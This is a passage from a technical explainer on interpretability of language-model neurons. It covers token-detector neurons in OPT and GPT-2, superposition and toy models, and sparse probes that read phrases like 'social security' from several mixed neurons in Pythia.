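Swish is exactly zero only when $x$ is zero, and it approaches zero slowly on the negative side. For an input of −2, GELU gives about −0.05 and Swish about −0.24. For an input of −5, GELU is zero to five decimal places, while Swish gives about −0.03. If every nonzero value counted as firing, almost every neuron would fire on every token.

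Counting the neurons that fire requires a cutoff on the absolute size of the activation. But a gated activation is a product, so its size doesn't show whether the gate was open. Suppose one neuron has a gate input of −5, which Swish turns into about −0.033, and its other factor is 6. Its activation is about −0.2. A second neuron has a gate input of 0.5, which Swish turns into about 0.31, and its other factor is 0.1, so its activation is about 0.03. A cutoff of 0.1 would count the first neuron as firing and the second as silent, even though only the second neuron's gate is open.

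In an informal test of Gemma 2 2B, a gated model with 26 layers of 9,216 neurons each, neurons passed a threshold on roughly 10 to 25% of tokens. The test used a handful of short prompts and covered all layers, so it is only a rough guide to the early layers. If the figure holds on average, about 900 to 2,300 neurons per layer are active on each token, compared with fewer than 30 in the sparse model from Cetin and colleagues.

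Activations below a cutoff can still affect a model's output. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that can reinforce the prediction "again" when its gate is slightly negative. ReLU would have set that gate value to zero. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), switching a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Swish to ReLU during fine-tuning made about 80% of its activations exactly zero, but the model was no longer competitive.

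### Neurons that respond to one word

A neuron that rarely fires does not necessarily respond to only one word. If fewer than 30 of 5,632 neurons fire on an average token, the average neuron fires on about 0.5% of tokens. Those tokens could all be one common word or a thousand different rare words.

Voita and colleagues tested the selectivity of OPT's neurons directly, on over 5 million tokens of text. A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes three steps:

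1. Between one and five tokens are enough to account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. The researchers then keep only the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain must together account for at least 95% of the firings.

They ignored the marker that begins each text, because it causes most of the firings of many neurons.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, with 600 firings on "weather", 300 on "Weather", 70 on "WEATHER" and 30 on other tokens. The first three tokens account for 97% of the firings, so the neuron passes the first step. Suppose also that it fires on nearly every "weather" and "Weather" but on only 70 of the 100 occurrences of "WEATHER". "WEATHER" then drops out, the other two tokens account for only 90% of the firings, and the neuron fails. It would have passed if "WEATHER" had occurred only 72 times and the neuron had fired on the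 same 70.

The test therefore requires a neuron to fire almost only on the tokens and almost every time they appear. In the SoLU model that Foote and colleagues studied, first-layer neurons mostly met only the first requirement, though under a stricter definition of firing.

OPT-66B's 5,351 token detectors make up 0.23% of its roughly 2.36 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864). Even if every detector were in the first half of the model, they would be less than 0.5% of the neurons there. Their share of active neurons must be higher, since so many early neurons never fire.

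Most of these neurons detect a word rather than a single token. Voita and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 5 that responds to four tokens for "weather", with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. Another, in layer 10, responds to eight tokens for "he", "him" and "himself". This exceeds the limit of five because the limit counts only the tokens needed to reach 95% of the firings, and rarer variants can fire the neuron too. Such a neuron can be said to respond to one word or to a small grammatical category, depending on the definition used.

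Most of the tokens detected in each layer are not detected in any lower layer. No layer of OPT-66B has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Examining only one layer would therefore reveal detectors for just a few percent of the vocabulary.

The number of detectors also grows with model size. In smaller OPT models, it rises over the first layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. Voita and colleagues ran a similar test on three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 per neuron, and the number of sequences with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters. They suggest that early layers have few enough features for some of them to have their own neurons in a large model.

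The test can be too strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. It rejects a neuron that fires strongly on "weather" and very faintly on hundreds of other words, even if the faint responses have no practical effect. It may also be too lenient for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that responds to one token in a million fires only about five times in the sample, so it has few chances to fail.

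### Unigram neurons in GPT-2

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found single-word neurons while investigating which neurons reappear when the same model is trained from a different random start. They took five medium-sized GPT-2 models that differed only in their random start, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. To correct for chance, they subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons.

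Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its average corrected correlation is above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the first model's 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small version of GPT-2.

The most common type of universal neuron was the unigram neuron, which fires nearly every time one particular word or word piece appears and hardly ever otherwise. Most unigram neurons were in the first two of the model's 24 layers. They make up only some of its 1,253 universal neurons. The model may have other unigram neurons that did not reappear in the other four models, which this method would miss.

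Some unigram neurons respond to more than one token. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

Many unigram neurons have near duplicates that fire on the same word, even though one neuron with larger output weights could replace two. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, however, and some differ in how they respond when the token is a whole word, the start of a longer word or a piece from the middle of one. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations the most likely. The neurons may make partly independent errors that average out. Or they may share one common word while each also responds to its own set of rarer features, which would mean that some neurons that look dedicated to one word are polysemantic.

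Universal neurons tend to have a strongly negative bias, so they are inactive most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. For most other neurons, the input to the nonlinearity is roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a few tokens that stand out.

GPT-2 also has neurons that fire on a large share of all tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found these mainly in the first quarter of the model, and they were rarely universal. So GPT-2's early layers contain both highly selective neurons and neurons that fire very often, which resemble those in the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model.

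### Why detect a token that the embedding already identifies?

A token detector seems redundant, since the residual stream already carries the token's identity. This is clearest for Pythia's first MLP layer, because the embedding table could have held everything that the layer adds. The only difference is that the first layer's attention reads the embedding without the MLP layer's addition, which is available to all later layers.

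Gurnee and colleagues suggest that unigram neurons extend the embedding. GPT-2 Medium has 50,257 tokens but only 1,024 numbers in each embedding, so the embeddings of different tokens have to overlap. A component that reads the stream with a dot product picks up some of this overlap. A negative bias can keep a neuron from firing on partial matches, so that it adds a vector for one word alone. GPT-2 also uses the same table to represent the tokens it reads and to score possible next tokens. Each word's vector has to serve both purposes, and a neuron can add information useful for only one of them.

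Detectors may also help remove information. Voita and colleagues compared each detector's output weights with the vectors that OPT uses to score possible next tokens, which shows what the neuron would promote or suppress if its output went straight to the end of the model. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of the detectors have output weights that point away from the vectors of the tokens that activate them.

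Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the identity of the current token while it builds a prediction of the next one. This makes particular sense in models like GPT-2, which use the same vectors for input and output. If the embedding of "weather" stayed in the residual stream unchanged, it would favour "weather" as the next word.

The 80% figure should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because a random vector would point away from about half of all tokens. The individual examples are stronger evidence, since the words that fire the neuron are among those it suppresses most. The method also measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output, and a neuron in layer 5 of a 64-layer model is followed by dozens of layers that may respond to it.

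In GPT-2, the neurons that fire on a large share of tokens also tend to reduce what they detect, because their output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights. Removing information from the residual stream may be a general function of early layers, with token detectors doing only a small part of it.

Some causal evidence suggests that selective early neurons matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero raised the model's prediction loss far more in the first layer than in deeper ones. This result fits both explanations, since the loss would rise whether the neurons normally add information about a word or remove it.

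### How much carries over to current models?

Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models with other activation functions. One clear difference is in dead neurons, which *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found concentrated in the initial layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 but consistently rare in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The paper suggests that they are rare in those models because of Swish. This is plausible because an inactive ReLU neuron receives no training signal and can get stuck, whereas Swish still passes some signal through.

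Gated models can have dead neurons too. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined Rnj-1, a gated model with 8.3 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as dead if it received almost no training signal and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. On a set of web pages, 5,633 of the 524,288 neurons met both criteria. These were concentrated in the early layers, and beyond layer ten they made up less than 0.1% of each layer. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, a newer model, about 28% of the neurons were dead.

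Almost the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and computer code, so they probably don't respond to a rare topic instead. Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to Muon, the algorithm that updated both models' weights during training. A neuron that receives small updates under Muon tends to keep receiving them, and a modified version of the algorithm prevented this in their own training runs. Muon can't explain the dead neurons in OPT, which predates it, but the result shows that early neurons can go unused for reasons unrelated to the number of features in the text.

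The evidence for removal is also weaker in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 of them, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. In the early-middle layers, neurons tended to write in a direction similar to the one they read. Such a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add something related, such as "Dublin". Neurons tended to write in the opposite direction mostly in late layers, whereas in GPT-2 they do so mostly in early ones. Gerstner and Schütze therefore question whether the findings on OPT and GPT-2 apply generally.

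Their result does not rule out detectors that suppress their own tokens. If 0.23% of the neurons in a gated model did this, they would not visibly change a layer-wide average. In Llama-3.2-3B, neurons that write something similar to what they read were most common in layers 7 to 11, just past the first quarter of the model. The first layer varied considerably between models.

Gating might make it easier for a neuron to be selective. Gerstner and Schütze found that a gated neuron often uses its two sets of input weights to detect the same concept in different ways. For example, in two dimensions, a neuron whose two sets of weights are both (1, 0) can be strongly positive for any input with a positive first coordinate, which is half of the plane. If the sets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which leaves a quarter of the plane. An input in the direction (1, 1) matches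 both sets well.

Newer work shows signs of single-token neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a first-layer neuron described as responding to tokens for "Answer", and another described as responding to a formatting marker that opens a message header. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the test on OPT because they don't show how often each neuron fires on other tokens. Applying that test to a gated model would require a cutoff for firing and separate counts for positive and negative activations.

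## Why would a model make one neuron respond to many unrelated tokens?

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than neurons, so features must share neurons. For early layers, this explanation works only if useful phrases far outnumber neurons, each phrase is rare, and the errors from sharing are easy to remove.

### More phrases than neurons

A model may need to detect more combinations of tokens than it has neurons, so some neurons would have to respond to several. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, but most of them never occur or mean no more than their parts, and nobody knows how many are worth detecting. Gurnee and colleagues base their argument on people's names. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it can probably recognise more people than that. A name usually takes several tokens,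 so the model has to detect the combination before it can add facts about the person. They doubt that sums of token embeddings could hold all those facts, in which case the model would need neurons to detect the names. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how many people GPT-3 can recognise.

It is easier to accept that many of the things a model learns about are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. A neuron that responded only to one of these people would be inactive almost all the time.

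Whether sharing pays depends on the errors it causes. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a small network that squeezes many features into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$$

If exactly one feature is present, at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

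where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The first sum is the cost of reconstructing the present feature badly. The second is the cost of false alarms for absent features.

Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2. Without a bias, the network reconstructs either feature perfectly but also gives a false alarm of 0.2 for the other. Increasing the squared length of both directions to 1.25 raises the dot product to 0.25. With both biases set to −0.25, the output is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 for the present feature and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the absent one, so the overlap causes no error as long as the two features never appear together. A network without the ReLU cannot remove false alarms, and it never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

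### When two features appear together

If both features in this example are present, each output is 1.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.25 instead of 1. Gurnee and colleagues call this simultaneous interference. Alternating interference, the error when only one of the two features is present, is much easier to remove because a threshold works well for separating strong inputs from weak ones. Removing simultaneous interference would require mapping 1 and 1.25 to the same value while still treating 0.25 as absent, but neither ReLU nor GELU levels off for large inputs.

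Rare features can share a neuron more easily because simultaneous interference, which occurs when both features are present, becomes rare faster than the features do. If two independent features each occur at one position in 1,000, exactly one of them is present at about two positions in 1,000, but both are present at only one in a million. If each feature becomes ten times rarer, the benefit of representing it falls by a factor of ten, as does alternating interference, which occurs when only one is present. Simultaneous interference falls by a factor of 100, so it hardly matters for rare features that don't tend to occur together. In toy models, features that often occur together tend not to share a neuron.

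N-grams are the extreme case of features that rarely occur together. Only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never occur there together. N-grams can also share a neuron more easily than features with continuous values, such as an object's height, because an n-gram is either present or absent. A small true value of a continuous feature can look the same as interference from a large value of another feature.

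With features that are binary and never coincide, Gurnee and colleagues show that any number $n$ of them fits into just two dimensions. The directions lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius $\alpha$, with

$$\alpha^2\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big)=1,\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The bias cancels the response to the nearest neighbours on the circle, and only the correct feature remains. For 10 features, $\alpha^2$ is about 5.2 and the bias about −4.2. For 100 features they are about 507 and −506, so the responses for a feature and its neighbour differ by only 0.2% before the bias is applied. In theory this packing recovers every feature perfectly, but very little noise would ruin the recovery.

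Another advantage of n-grams is that they are easy to recognise cleanly. To detect "social security", a neuron needs the current token and one piece of information from the attention layers about the previous token. This leaves a wide gap between its response to the phrase and its response to either word alone. By contrast, whether a text is in French may depend on many weak clues with no clear gap between yes and no, so the model may represent it more like a continuous quantity.

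N-grams are still subject to some simultaneous interference. Two phrases of different lengths can end at the same token, which can also have other features, such as a capital letter or a position inside computer code. If those features use the same neurons, both kinds of interference return.

The circle also suggests looking for large input weights combined with large negative biases in real models. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in their Pythia models and found that the early layers stood out. This fits heavy sharing, but it is weak evidence because the circle describes how features share the residual stream, with one output neuron for each feature, and because GPT-2's universal neurons, many of which detect a single word, also have strongly negative biases.

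### A worked example: 1,000 phrases in 100 neurons

An early layer has to detect phrases as well as store them. Let $x$ be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the current token is "security". A neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

outputs 1 when both are true and 0 in the other three cases. The same neuron can also detect "prime factors" if it gets input weights for those two words. Unfortunately, it will then fire on "social factors" and "prime security" as well. If a neuron serves 30 phrases with no words in common, it fires on those 30 and on 870 wrong combinations.

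Now take 100 such neurons and 1,000 phrases, and give each phrase three neurons at random. Each neuron then serves about 30 phrases, and reading a list of them would suggest no pattern at all. To detect a particular phrase, add up the activations of its three neurons. There are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100, which gives the following average numbers for the other 999 phrases:

| Neurons shared with the phrase | Number of other phrases | Sum on the phrase's three neurons |
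|---|---|---|
| 0 | 911 | 0 |
| 1 | 86 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 3 |

The phrase itself gives a sum of 3, so a threshold of 2.5 identifies it unless another phrase has the same three neurons. This overlap affects only about six of the 1,000 phrases, and a less random choice of neurons could avoid it. If each neuron were dedicated to one phrase, the same layer could detect only 100 phrases.

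Combining the three neurons quickly narrows down which phrase is present. When one of them fires, an average of about 30 other phrases could be responsible. The average falls to 0.6 when two fire and to 0.006 when all three fire.

The code also distinguishes real phrases from almost all wrong combinations of their words. "Social factors" fires only the neurons that "social security" and "prime factors" have in common, which is usually none. Of the 999,000 ways to join the first word of one phrase to the second word of another, about six would fire three neurons and be confused with a real phrase.

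This depends on phrases appearing one at a time. If ten could be present at once, about 26 of the 100 neurons would be active, and about 17 of the 990 absent phrases would have all three of their neurons active. Some other absent phrases would also pass the threshold, because two phrases together can drive a shared neuron harder than one phrase does.

The example makes the task easier than it is in a real model. Every neuron in the example responds with a strength of exactly 1, whereas real activations vary. If another phrase shares two of the three neurons and drives each to 1.3, the sum is 2.6, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so the wrong phrase is detected. With independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each neuron, the sum for the correct phrase would fall below 2.5 about 7% of the time. Words also recur in different phrases, as in "social security" and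 "social media", which increases the number of wrong combinations that fire several neurons. In a real model, the inputs $x$ and $y$ would also not be exactly 0 or 1, because token directions in the residual stream overlap.

It also doesn't specify which component reads the sum. A transformer doesn't have to decode every phrase, which would take 1,000 thresholding neurons in the next layer, one per phrase, and defeat the purpose of sharing. The three neurons each add their output weights to the residual stream, and a later component that needs a particular phrase can respond to the sum of those three vectors.

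A much denser code would be more prone to errors. Because only one of the 1,000 two-token phrases can occur at a time, ten on-off neurons, which have 1,024 patterns, would be enough to give each phrase its own pattern. But many of those patterns would differ in only one neuron, so one faulty activation would turn one phrase into another. Wrong combinations of words would also fire many more neurons.

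Unrelated features can sometimes share a neuron without being encoded across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. If the residual stream already indicates which kind of text is present, later layers can distinguish the two features without using any other neuron in that layer.

### What small networks learn

Training doesn't necessarily find a scheme that works in theory. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five ReLU neurons to reproduce ten features of differing importance, and kept the best of 1,000 runs at each feature frequency. When each feature was present at least half of the time, the network represented only five and gave each its own neuron. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared two. Once each feature was present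 4% of the time or less, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

These neurons only pass information along, so the team also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature takes two neurons:

$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were present 30% of the time or more, every neuron had a single feature. A few neurons became slightly mixed at 10%, and at 0.1% all of them were highly mixed. In between, the same layer contained both kinds, with the most important features tending to have neurons to themselves.

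Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron fires most strongly on its main feature, so a list of its top examples would suggest that it responds only to that feature, much like the misleading lists from real models. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan reports that the amount of mixing also depended on the activation function when Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, repeated the experiments.

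Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe a scheme very close to the worked example, which they call feature channel coding. Each feature has a code, meaning a set of neurons. The layer sends both inputs of an AND to the same set, and every neuron in the set computes $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$. They trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to report whether any of eight given pairs of inputs was present, and found from its weights that it had learned such codes. For example, the pair of inputs 3 and 11 used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and another pair used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14.

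Neuron 4 helped detect four of the eight pairs. It also fired when inputs 3 and 4 were both present, although they belong to different pairs. This is the same mistake as "social factors", and two features of the network limited its effect. First, inputs 3 and 4 had only two of these neurons in common, whereas inputs 3 and 11 shared six. Second, neuron 3 fired on the wrong combination and had a negative output weight, so it counted as evidence against a correct pair. When inputs 3 and 11 were both present, they pushed neuron 3 in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. Adding up only the neurons that fire for a phrase can therefore miss part of the computation.

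This result doesn't fit the superposition argument in one respect, because the network mixed pairs within neurons even though it had twice as many neurons as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one. If they are right, a mixed neuron isn't proof that the layer had too few neurons.

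They also tested how many features networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons could handle when each feature combined four inputs. Errors began to build up once there were about as many features as neurons, far short of the ten phrases per neuron in the worked example. But this task was much harder, because between four and six of the 32 inputs were on at a time and the negative examples deliberately contained three of the four inputs of a real feature. Phrases in text are rarer and easier to separate.

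Denser packing occurs in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which trains 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest when the loss was the squared error. It handled all 100 when the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another switched the strongest output to the second feature in every pair tested, so the combination of active neurons does control the output. Language models use neither of these losses, and the features here are continuous values, not phrases.

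### Storing features and computing them

The number of features that can share a layer depends on whether the layer stores or computes them, two cases that Shi and colleagues compare. If only a few features are present at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store $d$ features grows only with $\log d$, so a modest increase in width makes room for far more features. Computing pairs of features requires more width. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network of fixed depth and precision, with a design general enough to detect any list of $d$ pairs, needs a width that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d\log d}$.

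The number of pairs a layer can detect is limited because its weights have to specify which pairs to detect, and a layer with width $m$ has only about $m^2$ weights. Doubling the width therefore allows slightly less than four times as many pairs. A wide layer can still detect far more features than it has neurons, but not exponentially more. A network built for one particular list of pairs could be smaller.

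A construction by Hänni and colleagues, also from 2024 and described in the survey, mixes inputs even more. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. A given pair is detected by averaging all the neurons that read both members. Every neuron is incoherent by design, yet every possible pair can be detected from the layer. The guarantee only holds for very large networks, because the required width grows with the eighth power of $\log d$. For a million inputs, this factor alone is about 25 billion, so the proof gives no useful estimate for a real layer.

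Such codes need not be sparse. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model for computing all pairs of inputs, in which each pair is read out from a combination of many neurons instead of a handful. The pattern looked similar when the first layer's weights were random and never trained. Since some combinations of features can be read even from untrained neurons, finding a phrase in a layer's activations doesn't show that training put it there, let alone that the model uses a shared code.

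Outputs that share neurons can also fail together. In the worked example, a neuron that misfires adds to the sums of about 30 phrases at once. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the width a layer needs to compute combinations of rare features under two standards. One requires every output to be correct with high probability, and the other requires the average number of errors to approach zero. The second can require more dimensions, because a rare input may cause many errors at once when outputs share neurons.

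### Are early features few or many?

Elhage and colleagues had noticed that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and they argue that their toy models would predict this. They suggest that the layer may distinguish different readings of one token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Each combination of token and language is rare, so the toy models would predict that many combinations share neurons. Because the observation came before the explanation, it is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

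The explanation can't apply to Pythia's first MLP layer, which receives only the current token, so the features there would have to be properties of the token itself. Only one token can occupy a position, so token identities are as suitable for sharing neurons as phrases are. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that small sets of neurons represented particular prefixes and suffixes poorly, though a probe with access to many neurons did fairly well. They suspect that single-token properties don't have their own neurons because the embedding already supplies those properties.

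By contrast, Voita and colleagues argue that early layers deal with shallow patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough that they could perhaps even be listed. A large model therefore has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns. On this view, the shortage comes in later layers, where fine-grained meanings outnumber the available neurons.

The first half of OPT-66B has enough neurons to detect single tokens without making any two of them share a neuron. It has about 1.2 million neurons and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which makes more than 20 neurons per token. A single layer has too few to give each token its own neuron, but the neurons that detect tokens are spread over many layers.

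Unlike single tokens, phrases worth detecting could outnumber a model's neurons. Even if only one in 1,000 possible two-token sequences were worth detecting, there would be about 2.5 million of them, more than all the neurons in OPT-66B. Longer phrases and names would add to the total. The one-in-1,000 figure is arbitrary, and a much lower one would remove the shortage. Nobody has measured the true fraction, and the dispute depends largely on it.

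The neurons that Voita and colleagues found for three-token sequences are compatible with both dedicated neurons and a shared code, because a neuron could pass their test while responding to up to 50 unrelated sequences. If the phrases in the worked example were three tokens long, a neuron responding to 30 of them would pass, provided the wrong combinations were rare enough in real text.

The two positions are compatible if common words have their own neurons and the many rarer phrases share the rest. The absolute-value networks learned this kind of mixture at intermediate levels of rarity. OPT-66B has few enough token detectors that many neurons remain for shared codes. If language models behave like the toy models, words with detectors should be more frequent or more useful for prediction than words without them. Researchers could check this directly.

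Researchers still disagree about how sharing varies with depth. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the large weights and negative biases as a sign that sharing is heaviest in the first quarter of the model, while Voita and colleagues expect the model to have more room for dedicated neurons there than in later layers. The toy models can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many features each layer computes and how often those features occur.

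Most of the neurons in some of OPT's early layers are dead, meaning they never fire, which would be strange if phrases were competing for scarce neurons. But training may fail to use neurons that would have helped, as Wild and Anderson's experiments with smaller models suggest. In that case, features would be sharing only the neurons that training had kept active, and the layer's total width would overstate how many were available.

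## Can a phrase be read from several mixed neurons together?

If several early neurons jointly represent a phrase, and each also responds to other phrases, the phrase should be hard to identify from one neuron but easy to identify from a few together. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two-word phrases such as "social security". Their result is still the most direct evidence that real language models use such shared codes in their early layers.

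### The phrases and their near misses

The seven Pythia models in the study range from 70 million parameters (6 layers and 12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (32 layers and 524,288 neurons). The first layer of a Pythia model receives only the current token, so the search for phrases begins in the second layer (layer 1).

Gurnee and colleagues chose the phrases from the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic tokens in the test portion of the Pile. They removed pairs in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, because a neuron that responded to only one of the words could look like a detector for the pair. They then hand-picked 21 of the remaining pairs whose words mean something different together than apart, including "prime factors", "living room", "side effects" and "blood pressure".

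For each phrase, the design called for 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that end with the phrase and 8,000 that end with a near miss. For "social security", half of the near misses keep the first word, as in "social media", and half keep the second, as in "national security". Without them, a neuron that fires on every "security" would look like a detector for "social security". The probes use the neurons' activations on the last token of each passage.

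### How a sparse probe picks its neurons

A sparse probe can use at most $k$ of a layer's neurons, and the difficulty is choosing which ones. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so there are about 92 billion possible sets of three.

The quickest shortcut scores each neuron $j$ separately by how much its average activation differs between the two kinds of passage:

$$s_j=\text{mean}(a_j\mid\text{phrase})-\text{mean}(a_j\mid\text{near miss})$$

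A neuron that averages 2.0 on the phrase and 0.3 on the near misses scores 1.7. The researcher keeps the $k$ highest-scoring neurons and fits a logistic regression to their activations. This method can select redundant neurons, since two near-identical neurons will both score well even though the second adds little.

Gurnee and colleagues added two slower methods that consider neurons jointly. One trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats until only $k$ remain. The other is an exact search that can prove it has found the best set. They limited this search to 50 promising neurons and one minute, and it often ran out of time.

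The method of choosing neurons made little difference to F1. Averaged over all the features, most of which are not phrases, the best single neuron gave an F1 of 0.832 with the simple score and 0.831 with the exact search. With eight neurons, the simple score gave 0.890 and the exact search gave 0.902. The simple score took 0.3 seconds, while the exact search took 53 seconds. One randomly chosen neuron reached 0.573 and eight reached 0.755, so a moderately good F1 is weak evidence that the chosen neurons are special.

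F1 also depends on the ratio of near misses to phrases. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of 2,000 phrases and 95% of 8,000 near misses. It detects 1,900 phrases and raises 400 false alarms, so its recall is 0.95, its precision is 1,900/2,300, or 0.83, and its F1 is 0.88.

All the phrase neurons in the study had higher recall than precision. Gurnee and colleagues note that this is consistent with superposition, because a shared neuron fires on things other than its phrase. But the pattern would be likely even without sharing. In the example above, recall exceeds precision even though the error rates are equal, because there are four near misses for every phrase. The training in the study also gave the two classes equal total weight, which tends to produce roughly equal error rates.

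### Three neurons for "social security"

For each phrase, many single neurons separated it from its near misses almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on a much wider range of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they are not dedicated to one phrase. Their main example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, described earlier. They also show mixed responses for neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. That neuron is just the first in its layer, so mixed neurons are probably not rare.

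The probes missed this because every negative example shares a word with the phrase. "Prime factors" never appears among the negative examples for "social security", so a neuron that fires on both phrases can still get a perfect score.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined three neurons from the same layer that fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one word is present. Each also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other token combinations in the text they examined.

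The made-up activations below show how this can work.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| living room | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| side effects | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each of the three neurons responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security". A threshold of 8 on the sum of their responses still picks out "social security", because no other phrase drives all three at once.

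Gurnee and colleagues probe the activations after the nonlinearity because later layers can read such a sum from the residual stream. They also give examples from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B for all 21 phrases.

All other text is a much harder test of the sum than the near misses are, but a sum that passes it "almost perfectly" can still produce many false alarms when the phrase is rare. If "social security" made up one in 100,000 positions and only 0.01% of other positions passed the threshold, there would be about ten false alarms for every real occurrence. The paper-title neuron from the same study had this problem.

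The neurons may also respond to context. "Social security" tends to appear in text about pensions and benefits, and attention can bring information about those topics to the phrase's last token. A neuron might therefore respond to "security" in such text without detecting the word "social". Testing the neurons on "social security" in unrelated text, and on "national security" in text about pensions, would distinguish a response to the phrase from a response to its context.

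### Neurons compared with random mixtures

A phrase could also be readable from three neurons if its information were spread evenly over the layer and almost any three numbers carried enough of it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B by a random matrix, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They trained single-neuron probes on the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures with the largest differences in average activation, then compared the 50 best of each. They repeated this with five random matrices.

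Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did. For a typical phrase, between one and five neurons stood out, and the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. Neurons are therefore meaningful units for this task. In the BERT study, by contrast, random directions produced patterns as readily as the "neurons" did. The gap between individual neurons and mixtures may be larger than measured, because clues from the context can also help the mixtures.

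This result rules out a code unrelated to individual neurons, but each phrase could still have several dedicated neurons, since a dedicated neuron would also outperform a random mixture. The evidence that phrases share neurons comes from unrelated phrases that activate the same ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to estimate how many neurons carry each phrase. For this they measured the probe's logistic loss instead of its F1, because F1 depends only on whether the probe's answers are right. A probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% can have the same F1 as one that gives it 99%, although the second signal would be much easier for a later layer to use. The logistic loss is 0.51 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

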